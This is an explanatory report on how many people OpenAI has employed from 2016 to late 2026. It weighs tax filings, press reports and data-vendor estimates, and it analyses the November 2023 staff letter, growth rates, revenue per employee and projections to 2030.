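# OpenAI's employee headcount, from about 150 people in 2020 to several thousand

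## How OpenAI's staff is counted, and why published figures disagree

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, was founded in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Investors now value it among the largest companies in the world, and Deutscher (2026) covered its latest funding round that November in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Forecasters track OpenAI's staff because labor, like computing power, is an input to AI progress. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on the field, gave this reasoning in *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), which launched a public database on the leading developers. To estimate how quickly research effort is growing, forecasters need staff counts over time, but OpenAI doesn't publish them regularly.

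Much of the disagreement over OpenAI's size comes from people quoting profile-based estimates as if they were headcount. Headcount is the number of people a company employs on a given date. It excludes contractors, who work for the company through another firm or on a temporary contract and are not on its payroll. Data vendors derive profile-based estimates from LinkedIn profiles and similar records that name the company as employer.

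### What each kind of source can show

A statement from OpenAI is the best evidence, since only the company can see its payroll. But such statements are rare, and executives choose when to make them.

Official filings are signed and state what they count, but each covers only one legal entity. Form 990, the yearly return that US nonprofits file with the tax authority, counts everyone the nonprofit employed during the year, including people who left before December. It excludes the for-profit company to which most of OpenAI's staff moved. Accounts filed abroad are equally narrow and equally useful. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, found an average of 110 employees in the British accounts. A popular statistics page had put 312 OpenAI people in the United Kingdom a year earlier. Another entity may have employed some of them, but the gap is so wide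 that the higher number is hard to believe.

Press reports citing insiders are the main source of headcount figures for recent years. Fortune (2026), for example, relayed a March 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff. That report relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge. Insiders can see internal numbers, and an established outlet risks its reputation if it publishes wrong ones. But the figures are round, and the reports seldom specify whether the count includes contractors or when it was made.

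Accounts by current and former staff are more reliable on the effects of OpenAI's growth than on its exact headcount, because employees can observe those effects without seeing payroll records. Calvin French-Owen, a former engineer, described a shared code repository that had become a dumping ground and a large contingent of hires from Meta, according to Dataconomy.

Profile-based estimates should rank last as sources for OpenAI's total headcount. Unlike the better sources, though, they come out monthly or even weekly, break staff down by job and city, and cover periods when nobody at the company gave a figure. A vendor that keeps its method fixed may also show correctly whether headcount rose or fell, even if its total is wrong.

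### How Epoch AI builds its series

Epoch AI uses public reports and excludes vendors' proprietary databases so that anyone can check the sources. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) lists four types of staff count: the full company, a main AI division, a single division or role, and contractors. The first two types include only full-time, permanent staff. Each record also gives the date the count applied, the date the source published it, and a confidence grade. "Confident" means an official or primary source gave a specific figure, "Likely" means the source was secondary but credible, such as a news report, and "Uncertain" covers anything less reliable. The sample record is OpenAI's 2016 count of 52 people, which comes from its Form 990 and is graded "Confident".

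Headcount reports come irregularly. To fill the gaps in its comparison of revenue per employee, Epoch AI assumed that staff kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. For example, if the last report gave 3,000 people and staff had been growing by 4% a month, the estimate four months later would be 3,000 × 1.04⁴, or about 3,510.

The method inherits any error in the dates, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a count reported on one day may have been obtained months earlier. Organization charts from the news site The Information are a likely example. The chart by Palazzolo and Muppidi (2025), in *OpenAI*, gave "more than 3,000 employees" in late November 2025. Compared with the 4,500 of the following March, that implies growth of 50% in under four months, or an annual growth factor (the number by which headcount is multiplied in a year) of about 3.6. The updated chart, by Palazzolo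 (2026), in *OpenAI*, still gave roughly 4,500 in July 2026, which would mean that hiring had stopped. Neither is plausible, so the charts probably used old numbers. Anyone who projected forward from the first two figures would have greatly overestimated later headcount.

Epoch AI warns that companies may count staff differently and that they outsource different amounts of work, so two companies with the same headcount can use different amounts of labor.

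### Five figures for one summer

Vendors' estimates of OpenAI's headcount in mid-2025 differ by more than a factor of two. *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2025), from the sales-software firm Unify, gave 2,659, while *OpenAI* (2025), from Clay, another sales-software firm, gave 5,527. *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* (2026), from the workforce-data vendor Revelio Labs, gives 5,687 for the second quarter of 2025. SQ Magazine, a statistics site, printed Unify's number beside two larger ones.

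| Publisher | Date | Staff | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | July 11, 2025 | 2,659 | Not stated |
| Clay | June 9, 2025 | 5,527 | Not stated |
| Revelio Labs | Second quarter of 2025 | 5,687 | All workers, contractors included |
| SQ Magazine | July 2025 | 6,400 | Not stated |
| SQ Magazine | 2025 | 7,077 | Full-time, remote and contract workers |

These pages are examples of the disagreement, and none of them should be used to resolve it. Unify's page has the most obvious errors. Its header lists 5,012 people in New York, nearly twice OpenAI's supposed total, while the table further down lists 174. The header also lists 650 people in engineering, while the table lists 1,480. Unify's page for Unifyr, a company of 72 people, gives the same 5,012 for New York and 650 for engineering, because these numbers are filler that nobody removed from the template.

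The total is suspect too. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026), dated nine months later, still lists 2,659 employees, although its count for San Francisco had risen from 1,198 to 1,767 and its count for New York from 174 to 244. The categories still add up to the old total only because "Other" fell from 1,030 to 300. Someone, or some script, updated the city counts but not the total. Of the mid-2025 figures, 2,659 is also the closest to the one in the press, since The Information was using roughly 3,000 later that year, but this is weak evidence that the page is reliable.

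Clay's estimates of OpenAI's headcount are volatile. On April 28, 2025, Clay listed 4,516 employees, down 34.84% in a month, which implies about 6,930 in March. Its count rose to 5,312 by June 2 and 5,527 a week later, with the same "monthly change" of 14.43% on both dates. OpenAI was in the middle of a hiring boom and did not lose 2,400 people in April and regain a thousand by June. The swings almost certainly came from changes in the pool of profiles or in how Clay matched them.

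SQ Magazine contradicts itself on OpenAI's headcount. It attributes the figure of 7,077 employees to internal communications about staff bonuses, but says elsewhere that the bonuses went to about 1,000 people, roughly a third of the workforce. That would put the workforce at about 3,000.

Revelio Labs gives very different headcounts for OpenAI under different entity names. At the end of 2025, it listed 7,450 people under "OpenAI Foundation", the name of the nonprofit, which it classes as a financial services company. In the same month, its page *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* (2025) listed 464 people under OpenAI OpCo LLC, described there as an AI research and deployment company. A reader who saw only the second page would conclude that OpenAI was about a sixteenth of the size the first implies.

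### Where the extra people come from

Vendors' descriptions of their methods reveal some of the causes, the clearest of which is the inclusion of contractors. According to its *FAQs*, Revelio Labs counts contingent workers, whom companies leave out of their annual reports. The number of contractors in its OpenAI count is unknown, so attributing most of the excess to them is an inference.

Revelio Labs also weights its profiles to account for people who don't have one online. If 90% of American engineers have a profile, each profile counts as 1.1 engineers, and if only a quarter of German nurses do, each counts as four. According to Revelio Labs' *Methodologies*, subsidiaries' staff are counted under the parent by default, which probably explains the large headcount listed under the Foundation's name. This applies retroactively, so Whole Foods staff count as Amazon's from 2008, nine years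 before Amazon bought the chain. OpenAI's acquisitions could inflate its headcount for earlier years in the same way, though by an unknown amount.

LinkedIn's counts also include profiles that should not be there. People Data Labs' *Exploring Employee Headcount Accuracy* (2024) is a competitor's sales pitch and should be read as one, but its examples are concrete. LinkedIn showed nearly 4,000 employees at Railway, a cloud-computing firm with at most 50, because thousands of railroad workers had been linked to its page. LinkedIn listed 839 employees at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, but about 15% of those profiles were incomplete and mostly irrelevant. People Data Labs thinks this inflation matters most for well-known companies, a group that includes OpenAI.

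Fake accounts can distort LinkedIn-based headcounts even for very large employers. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that 576,562 LinkedIn accounts listed Apple as their current employer on October 10, 2022, and that half of them were gone the next day. Amazon's count fell by a third. A second firm that tracks profiles saw smaller drops of 7 to 10%, compared with a normal daily variation of about 1%. LinkedIn would not discuss the purge. OpenAI's count may also include fake accounts. This is an inference, but Clay's April drop would be consistent with it.

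People are slow to update their profiles when they change jobs, so counts based on profiles include some people who have left and miss some new hires. Revelio Labs corrects for this with a model that predicts job changes not yet visible in profiles, so its figures for the latest quarters are partly forecasts.

On rough assumptions, the milder faults do not explain the whole gap. If OpenAI had 3,000 real employees, all with profiles, and irrelevant profiles made up 15% of the pool, as at Anthropic, counting every profile as 1.1 people would give an estimate of about 3,900. Revelio Labs estimated 5,687. The remainder would have to come from contractors, false profiles on a larger scale, or other entities' staff, and the public evidence does not establish their proportions.

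### How a false jump arises

The best-known growth figure for OpenAI's headcount results from mixing sources. *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (Mortensen, 2024), on the website of the marketing-software firm SEO.ai, gives a year-by-year timeline that ends with 770 employees in 2023 and 3,531 in September 2024, a rise of 358.6%. The arithmetic is correct, but the 770 is a press figure from November 2023, and the 3,531 looks like a profile-based estimate. The page breaks it down by university and field of study, and lists 230 people in education and 106 in community and social services, compared with 173 in research. The country figures (3,144 in the United States, 312 in the United Kingdom and 221 in India) add up to 3,677, more than the stated total.

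Revelio Labs' series shows how much of such a jump comes from switching between kinds of sources. The series rises 38%, from 3,124 people at the end of 2023 to 4,322 in the third quarter of 2024. Starting from the press figure of 770 instead makes the rise 461%. That is a 5.6-fold increase, the product of a factor of 4.1 from switching sources and a factor of 1.4 from growth. SQ Magazine copied Mortensen's timeline and extended it with the 6,400 figure.

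The splice may also have misled a careful researcher. In an online discussion among forecasters in autumn 2025, he compared the market-research figures he had relied on with Epoch AI's. He wrote that the two had agreed until the end of 2023, but that the press counts then ran at about half the vendors' level, and he did not know why. He noted that vendors and news outlets both have a commercial reason to be accurate, though vendors keep much of their method private, and that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had cautioned against the higher numbers. His data came partly from intermediaries, including SEO.ai. If his vendor figures included Mortensen's 770, which is itself a press figure, then the two sets agreed up to 2023 partly because both contained press figures. This is an inference, but Revelio Labs' own series supports it, since it was already four times the press count at that date.

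Projections of OpenAI's headcount depend a good deal on the source. The researcher found an annual growth factor of 2.0 with the vendors' numbers and projected about 26,000 employees in July 2027. With Epoch AI's numbers, he found a factor of 1.7 and projected about 7,400.

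## From about a hundred staff to 770, 2018 to November 2023

OpenAI's earliest headcounts come from tax filings, because the original nonprofit, OpenAI Inc., employed the staff directly until 2019. Epoch AI took its figure of 52 people for 2016 from the Form 990. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* reproduces the 2018 return, which gives 113. The two figures are comparable because they come from the same question on the same form, and they imply growth of about 50% a year.

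Because the form includes people who left during the year, each year's figure, such as the 113 for 2018, is somewhat higher than the headcount on any given day. The count also includes part-timers, such as David Lansky, OpenAI's general counsel at the time. Epoch AI treats its figure of 52 as the number of full-time, permanent staff on the last day of 2016, but the true number was probably a little lower.

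### How the nonprofit's count fell to two

In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and the new company could take money from investors and offer employees something like startup equity, with capped returns for both. OpenAI LP already employed most of the staff, "around 100 people", who worked on capabilities, safety and policy. The nonprofit kept some educational programs and policy work.

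Pay records show when individuals moved. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* lists what officers and top earners received from the nonprofit and, separately, from related organizations. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, received $175,000 from the nonprofit in 2018 and nothing from related organizations. In 2019 he received $29,167 from the nonprofit, equal to two months of his 2018 pay, and $234,274 from related organizations. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, received the same amounts as Sutskever from the nonprofit in both years, so the two men probably changed employer around the start of March 2019, just before the announcement. Wages for the nonprofit's staff other than officers and key employees fell from $12.2 million in 2018 to about $364,000 in 2020.

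The nonprofit's employee count also fell, to 11 in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, down 90% in two years. That count leaves out the employees of OpenAI LP, the company the nonprofit controlled. The return lists GPT-3, the large language model that made OpenAI's name among developers, as one of the year's achievements, but credits it to the nonprofit's control of OpenAI LP. At least some of the 11 seem to have been moving to the company. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, received $114,803 from the nonprofit that year and $118,890 from related organizations.

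OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists two employees, while the company had about 770 staff in November of that year. ProPublica lists only two people whom the nonprofit paid in 2023: Chris Clark, its secretary and treasurer, who received $50,000, and Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for a few days in November and received $3,720. They may be the two employees on the return, but it also reports zero salary costs for the nonprofit, which is hard to reconcile with either payment.

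### The figure of 150 for 2020

No first-hand source supports the common figure of about 150 people for 2020. One secondary timeline gives 150 for 2019 and 250 for 2020, while another gives 100 and 120. The lower figures at least resemble contemporary evidence. The 100 matches OpenAI's announcement, and the 120 matches *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I.* (Kahn, 2020), a January 2020 Fortune article that put OpenAI's staff at "120 researchers".

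Kahn's is the best dated count for that year, but he may have used "researchers" loosely for everyone, since OpenAI had described its hundred people ten months earlier as working on capabilities, safety and policy, without mentioning finance or recruiting. If Kahn meant only researchers, the total was higher. In its 2018 return, the nonprofit charged about 22% of staff wages to management and the rest to its programs. If the same share of staff did administrative work in early 2020, 120 researchers would imply about 153 people. This estimate is crude because administrators usually earn less than AI researchers, so they would be a larger share of the staff than of the payroll.

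A second approach is to interpolate between earlier and later counts. Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (August 2022) estimated that about 100 researchers worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and 15 on policy. He put researchers at around half of the organization, which implies about 290 staff. If headcount grew at a constant rate from 100 in March 2019 to 290 in August 2022, it rose about 36% a year, and OpenAI had about 130 people in January 2020, 150 in the middle of the year and 175 at the end.

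So 150 is a sensible estimate for mid-2020, but it doesn't seem to come from an actual count. A fair range for the year is 120 to 190. The low end is based on Kahn's 120 being the whole staff in January, and the high end is based on a staff of 153 in January and steady growth to 290. The timeline's 250 for 2020 looks too high, because it would mean OpenAI added only 40 people by the summer of 2022.

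Much of this comes from Hilton's post, which he wrote while working at OpenAI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, reviewed a draft. In March 2026, Hilton added a warning that many of the post's claims no longer held and that OpenAI's leaders tended to make misleading statements. The warning casts more doubt on what he wrote about the leaders' motives than on his team sizes, which an employee could roughly observe. His implied total also agrees with the "around 300" that *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reported five months later.

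### The departures to Anthropic

Around the end of 2020, a group of employees left OpenAI and later founded Anthropic, now one of its main rivals. Kahn put the group at a dozen researchers and other staff, many of whom had worked on safety. According to eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, Dario Amodei left with his sister Daniela and a dozen others, 14 people in all. Both sources date the departures to 2021, while Hilton places them at the end of 2020. People probably left over several weeks or months.

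Twelve to 14 departures would be 7 or 8% of a staff of 175. Interpolating between published headcounts suggests OpenAI was adding about five people a month, so it could have made up the loss in about three months. No headcount was published close enough to the date of the departures to show whether headcount fell.

Hilton's post gives no total for the departures. He was responding to a narrower claim, that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had gone to Anthropic. The main alignment group at the time, the Reflection team, had seven members. When Hilton wrote, four of them still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic. He had excluded interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, where the loss was heavier. Chris Olah, who had led that research, co-founded Anthropic. Several of his former team members stayed at OpenAI, but most of those who stayed moved to other work,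 and most of the interpretability research stopped. Hilton later added that his point about the Reflection team did not give a complete picture of the split.

Headcount understates what OpenAI lost when Dario Amodei left, because it counts him the same as a new hire. The nonprofit's 2018 tax return lists him as research director and one of its best-paid employees.

### The doubling in 2023

OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 later that year, according to The Information. It gave no month for the second figure, but newspapers used the same number on November 20. Growing from 375 to 770 over nine months is equivalent to growing about 2.6-fold in a year.

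| Date | Staff | Source | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Around 100 | OpenAI | OpenAI LP only |
| January 2020 | 120 | Kahn | "Researchers" |
| August 2022 | About 290 | Hilton | All staff, inferred from the number of researchers |
| January 2023 | Around 300 | Kahn | "Staff" |
| February 2023 | 375 | The Information | Employees |
| November 2023 | 770 | The Information and newspapers | Employees |

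The January and February figures for 2023 are too far apart to be from consecutive months, since staff would have grown by a quarter in a few weeks. Kahn's figure is round and was probably somewhat old when he published it, but documents he obtained roughly support it. In them, OpenAI projected spending $89.31 million on staff in 2022, excluding stock options. For 300 people, that is about $300,000 each, which is plausible for an AI lab in San Francisco.

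OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and more than a million people used it within five days. Hiring had probably begun to accelerate before the release. OpenAI added about five people a month between March 2019 and August 2022, about 14 a month from then until February 2023, and about 44 a month between February and November. Hiring someone usually takes months, so OpenAI must have begun recruiting many of those who had joined by February before anyone knew that ChatGPT would succeed. OpenAI's executives told Kahn that its popularity had surprised them.

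ChatGPT is a more plausible explanation for the much faster hiring after February. OpenAI now had a product with millions of users and was preparing a paid version. The documents Kahn saw projected just under $30 million in revenue for 2022, $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion, more than a hundred times what OpenAI had expected to spend on staff in 2022. But no public source breaks down by job the 395 people OpenAI added after February, so the number who came to work on ChatGPT is unknown.

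Other AI companies grew about as fast without a product as popular as ChatGPT. According to The Information, Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people in the same year, the language-model developer Cohere from 150 to 275, and the video company Synthesia from 139 to 300. The Information attributed the hiring to the huge sums these companies had raised. ChatGPT may still have contributed to their growth, since it drew investors to the whole field.

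OpenAI did not yet plan to build a large sales force. Brockman told Kahn that hiring thousands of salespeople "might actually change what this company is" and that he was glad to have a partner, Microsoft, that had already done it.

### The letter of November 20

The best evidence for the 770 figure comes from the crisis that began on Friday, November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. By Sunday night the directors had rejected attempts to bring him back and named Shear interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. On Monday, November 20, employees sent the board a letter demanding that every director resign and that Altman return. They warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

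Early reports on Monday put the number of signatures at more than 490, and then at 505 out of a reported 700 employees. The count later passed 700 of roughly 770, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. By the end of the day it was 747 of 770, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times.

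| Signatures | Reported staff | Share of reported staff | Share of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 490 | Not part of this tally | | 64% |
| 505 | 700 | 72% | 66% |
| Over 700 | About 770 | 91% | 91% |
| 747 | 770 | 97% | 97% |

The reported headcount rose from 700 to 770 within hours. OpenAI did not hire 70 people that Monday, so the 700 was probably a rounded or outdated number that reporters replaced when they got a better one. The lower total made early support look stronger than it was, because 505 signatures were 72% of 700 but only 66% of 770. The wrong total was easy to miss with 505 signatures, but 747 signatures out of 700 employees would have been 107%.

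The signatures on the letter are why the figure of 770 is so well supported. Outsiders usually cannot check a press figure for OpenAI's staff, but if all the signers were employees and nobody signed twice, OpenAI had at least 747 employees that day. The true total could have been higher than 770, but a much higher one would not fit the reports that nearly all the staff signed. If Revelio Labs' estimate of 3,124 for the end of that year were right, the signers would have been 24% of the workforce. That estimate includes contractors, who may never have seen the letter, but they would have had to outnumber employees by three to one to explain the difference.

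The signatures are stronger evidence for the figure of 770 than the matching press reports. Several newspapers and The Information gave that number, but they may all have got it from the same people inside OpenAI.

### What the signatures showed about loyalty

Many people took the letter as proof of the staff's loyalty to Altman, and some evidence supports this. Early counts showed that about two-thirds of employees had signed. Murati signed, although the board had made her interim chief executive on the Friday. She had planned to bring Altman and Brockman back. The signers refused to work with people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". Many employees had also posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X before the letter came out.

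But employees also had a financial reason to sign, whatever they thought of Altman. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were planning to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Thrive had not yet sent the money, and the South China Morning Post reported that the sale could fall through if Altman did not return. Some other investors were considering writing their holdings down to zero. A later article, which Slashdot summarized, described employees who feared losing the chance to sell millions of dollars' worth of equity.

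Signing also carried little risk. Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. The letter did not commit anyone to leaving. Later reports described employees who had little wish to work at Microsoft, which suggests that some of them signed hoping they would never have to go. For them, the letter was a bargaining move to save OpenAI that would work only if the board believed the threat.

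There were also reports of peer pressure to sign. That pressure would have grown with the number of signatures, since once 700 people had signed, those who hadn't were a small and conspicuous minority. The early figure of 66% is therefore probably a better guide to conviction than the final 97%, though some late signers may have been asleep or offline when the letter first went around.

Sutskever's signature is the clearest reason not to treat the tally as a vote of confidence. He sat on the board that dismissed Altman and played a leading part in the decision. Staff put growing pressure on him over the weekend to change sides, The Irish Times reported, and on Monday he apologized publicly and became one of the 747 signers. Altman returned before the signers had to choose between joining Microsoft and staying, so nobody knows how many would have left.

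## From 770 to about 4,500, and the plan for 8,000, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI passed 1,000 employees in the first half of 2024. Calvin French-Owen, a former engineer, worked there from May 2024 to June 2025, according to *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025). In a post he wrote after leaving, quoted in Briefly's *Reflections on OpenAI*, he said the company had "a little over 1,000 people" when he joined and "over 3,000" a year later.

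He also wrote that he was in the top 30% by tenure, which is roughly compatible with his two totals. Thirty percent of 3,000 is 900 people, so if about 1,050 worked there when he joined, about 150 of them, or one in seven, had left within the year. These are all round numbers, so the true departure rate could be 5% or 20%.

A New York Times count from September 2024 falls between them. Siegler (2024), in *OpenAI's Messy Metamorphosis*, quoted the newspaper's figure of more than 1,700 employees, 80% of whom had started after ChatGPT's release. The 80% is probably a little low, because it implies that about 340 employees had joined before the release. OpenAI had only around 300 staff at about that time, and some of them had since quit. If a tenth had left, newcomers made up about 84%.

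In August 2025, the day before OpenAI launched its GPT-5 model, Altman told staff that about 1,000 researchers and engineers would get quarterly bonuses for two years. NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout* described them as approximately a third of the full-time workforce, which implies about 3,000 people. Both figures are rough, so the total could be anywhere from 2,600 to 3,500. The fraction may not be independent evidence, since a reporter could have calculated it from the already reported headcount of 3,000.

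The count for the end of 2025 is better sourced. It comes from data OpenAI had shared with investors, which The Wall Street Journal used to compare the company's pay with that of 18 other technology companies before they went public. TechSpot reported that the comparison showed stock awards averaging about $1.5 million per worker across a staff of about 4,000, which implies about $6 billion in stock a year. A company that misleads its investors about such figures can end up in court, so this count deserves more trust than one from an unnamed insider.

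The figure of 4,500 comes from the Financial Times story of March 21, 2026. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and OpenAI did not immediately comment. The figure is still plausible, because OpenAI had 4,000 employees less than three months earlier.

| Date | Staff | Source | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | A little over 1,000 | French-Owen | "People" |
| September 2024 | More than 1,700 | The New York Times | Employees |
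| June 2025 | Over 3,000 | French-Owen | "People" |
| August 2025 | About 3,000 | NDTV | Full-time workforce, inferred from the bonuses |
| End of 2025 | About 4,000 | TechSpot | Staff, from data for investors |
| March 2026 | About 4,500 | Financial Times | Staff |

### The plan for 8,000

The same Financial Times story reported that OpenAI planned to have about 8,000 staff by the end of 2026. According to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, the newspaper calculated that this meant hiring about 12 people a day. That is correct if weekends are included, since 3,500 people over 285 days is 12.3 a day, or about 18 per working day.

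OpenAI had to hire more people than that, because it also had to replace those who left. If one in seven leaves each year, as French-Owen's figures suggest, the company needed about 4,200 new people, or 15 a day. Its headcount had grown by about six a day in the first months of 2026, so the plan called for growth at roughly twice that pace.

Some of the new staff could come from acquisitions. Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, noted that in that March alone OpenAI had agreed to buy Astral, a startup that makes tools for programmers, and Promptfoo, which works on AI security. But such startups are usually small, and OpenAI would have to buy dozens of them to make much difference to its target of 3,500 new staff.

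### Did hiring stall after March?

The Information's organization chart showed roughly 4,500 employees at OpenAI in July 2026, nearly four months into the plan. The company would have had about 5,900 by then if hiring had been on schedule, and about 5,200 even at the slower pace of early 2026.

The figure in the July chart was almost certainly old. The Information had printed the same sentence, with "roughly 4,500 employees", word for word on March 26, five days after the Financial Times story. The editors seem to have updated the names on the chart but not the total.

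Other evidence suggests that OpenAI kept hiring. In February, Fortune (2026) counted over 450 open roles at the company in the United States. On August 21, FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page that tracks job boards, listed 749 in all locations. Vacancies are a poor measure of hiring, and some of these had been open for more than two years, but a company that had stopped recruiting would probably have taken most of them down. Revelio Labs' estimate of headcount rose from 7,450 at the end of 2025 to 10,021 in June 2026. Those figures are far too high, but the same percentage increase would take 4,000 employees to about 5,400.

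There is no known press count for August to December 2026. If headcount kept growing by six people a day after March, OpenAI had about 6,100 employees in early December. If the company kept to its plan, it had about 7,700. The lower end of that range is more likely, because the higher end requires OpenAI to have doubled its pace of growth immediately and sustained it for nine months. OpenAI may publish a firm number when it lists on the stock market, which it plans to do in 2027. It will have to publish a prospectus, which is where Epoch AI found other technology companies' headcounts at listing.

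### The growth factor

From November 2023 to March 2026, OpenAI's headcount rose from 770 to about 4,500, a factor of 5.8 in 28 months. It doubled about every 11 months on average, slower than in 2023, when it doubled in nine months.

The average hides a steady slowdown, which appears when the period is split at the better counts.

| Period | Staff at start and end | Annual growth factor | People added per month |
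|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 2023 | 375 to 770 | 2.6 | 44 |
| November 2023 to September 2024 | 770 to 1,700 | 2.7 | 98 |
| September 2024 to June 2025 | 1,700 to 3,000 | 2.1 | 138 |
| June 2025 to March 2026 | 3,000 to 4,500 | 1.7 | 163 |
| March to December 2026, as planned | 4,500 to 8,000 | 2.1 | 374 |

OpenAI added more people per month in each successive period, but its percentage growth rate fell. Rounding does not explain the slowdown. French-Owen's "over 3,000" is a minimum, and if the true number was 3,300, growth after June 2025 was even slower, at a factor of about 1.5 a year. The plan for 8,000 would have required faster growth than in the previous nine months, but only a return to the average rate since 2023.

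### Revenue per employee

OpenAI's revenue grew much faster than its staff. Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama* that its annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $1.6 billion in late 2023. That was $2.1 million for each of its 770 employees. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, used Epoch AI's data to put annualized revenue at about $24 billion in early 2026. OpenAI then had 4,500 employees, so that was $5.3 million per employee.

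Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had grown by a factor of 3.4 a year since it first reached $1 billion. Headcount grew by a factor of 2.1 a year, so revenue per employee rose by about 60% a year. For comparison, Epoch AI calculated $5.1 million per employee for the chipmaker Nvidia from its annual report. The comparison somewhat favors OpenAI, because Nvidia's figure uses a full year of actual revenue, while OpenAI's uses annualized revenue, which for a fast-growing company is higher than what it has earned over the past year.

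*An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI’s revenue had tripled in a year, from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion. But at the end of November 2026 it was roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below what the company had expected. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, took the November figures from a Wall Street Journal report that cited anonymous sources. OpenAI would not tell her how it calculates its revenue figure.

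Dividing $50 billion by the outdated headcount of 4,500 gives $11 million per employee. A more realistic headcount of 6,100 to 7,700 gives $6.5 million to $8.2 million. If OpenAI kept hiring during the two flat months, revenue per employee fell by between 6 and 10%.

### Extrapolating to 2030

Jeffrey Heninger, who had compared vendors' figures with Epoch AI's, extrapolated both series in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. The press-based series grows by a factor of 1.7 a year from 7,400 OpenAI employees in 2027, reaching 37,000 in 2030 and 180,000 in 2033. The vendors' series reaches 210,000 in 2030 and 1.8 million in 2033.

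Later counts are closer to the press-based version. Traced backward from 7,400 in July 2027, its curve gives about 3,300 employees at the end of 2025 and 3,750 in March 2026. The reported figures were 4,000 and 4,500, each about 20% higher. Heninger's estimates were somewhat low, but his growth rate was right for the months after June 2025. The vendor version started from 7,400 employees in 2025, nearly twice the number OpenAI gave its investors.

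If headcount grows from 4,500 in March 2026 by a factor of 1.7 a year, it reaches about 8,900 in July 2027 and 44,000 in July 2030. With a factor of 2.1, it reaches about 11,600 and 108,000, so a modest difference in the growth rate more than doubles the 2030 figure.

Heninger assumed that growth stays exponential and that OpenAI will not run short of people to hire before 2033. He acknowledged that this is fragile, writing that he was going to "recklessly extrapolate". Some of his sources gave only a year or a month, so he had to pick a day, and he found that other choices could change the growth factor by as much as 0.4. Over the three years from 2027 to 2030, a change of that size would shift the projection of 37,000 to anywhere from 16,000 to 69,000. He also extended the vendor trend to 2047, which gives OpenAI 32 billion employees, and called the result ridiculous.

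The pay figures suggest a limit well before that. If 37,000 people each received the average stock award of 2025, OpenAI would grant about $55 billion in stock a year, more than its annualized revenue in November 2026. Awards will presumably shrink as the company hires more ordinary staff, and revenue will probably grow. The trend line doesn't account for either change, but reaching 37,000 by 2030 requires at least one of them on a large scale.

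### Whether AI agents will slow hiring

The case for continued hiring is mainly commercial. OpenAI was losing business customers to Anthropic in early 2026, according to payment data cited in Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026), and it wanted more people to sell to companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* also linked the plan to Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents inside a company's own processes, which often requires developers at the customer's site. In 2023 Brockman had been glad to leave large-scale selling to Microsoft, but the plan for 8,000 employees suggests that OpenAI no longer wanted to do so.

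The revenue target is another reason to hire. dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026) reported that OpenAI is aiming for $105 billion in 2027. At the current revenue per employee, that would take 13,000 to 16,000 people. OpenAI could reach the target with far fewer if revenue per employee rose, as it did every year up to 2026, but the flat autumn makes this harder to count on.

At a livestreamed town hall in early 2026, about two months before the Financial Times story, however, Altman said that OpenAI planned to "dramatically slow down" its staff growth because it expected to do much more with fewer people. IT Brief UK reported this as part of a broader prediction that AI co-workers would take over more office work. Futurism quoted his warning against hiring very aggressively and then discovering that AI can do much of the work, and speculated that the company's losses were the real reason for the planned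 slowdown.

OpenAI's losses are a weak explanation for restraint in hiring. Forlini reported that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026. If 3,500 additional employees cost $400,000 each in cash, they would add $1.4 billion a year, or about 3% of that, so nearly all the savings would have to come from computing. Stock awards are a stronger reason for restraint, since they dilute the holdings of investors OpenAI needs for its listing.

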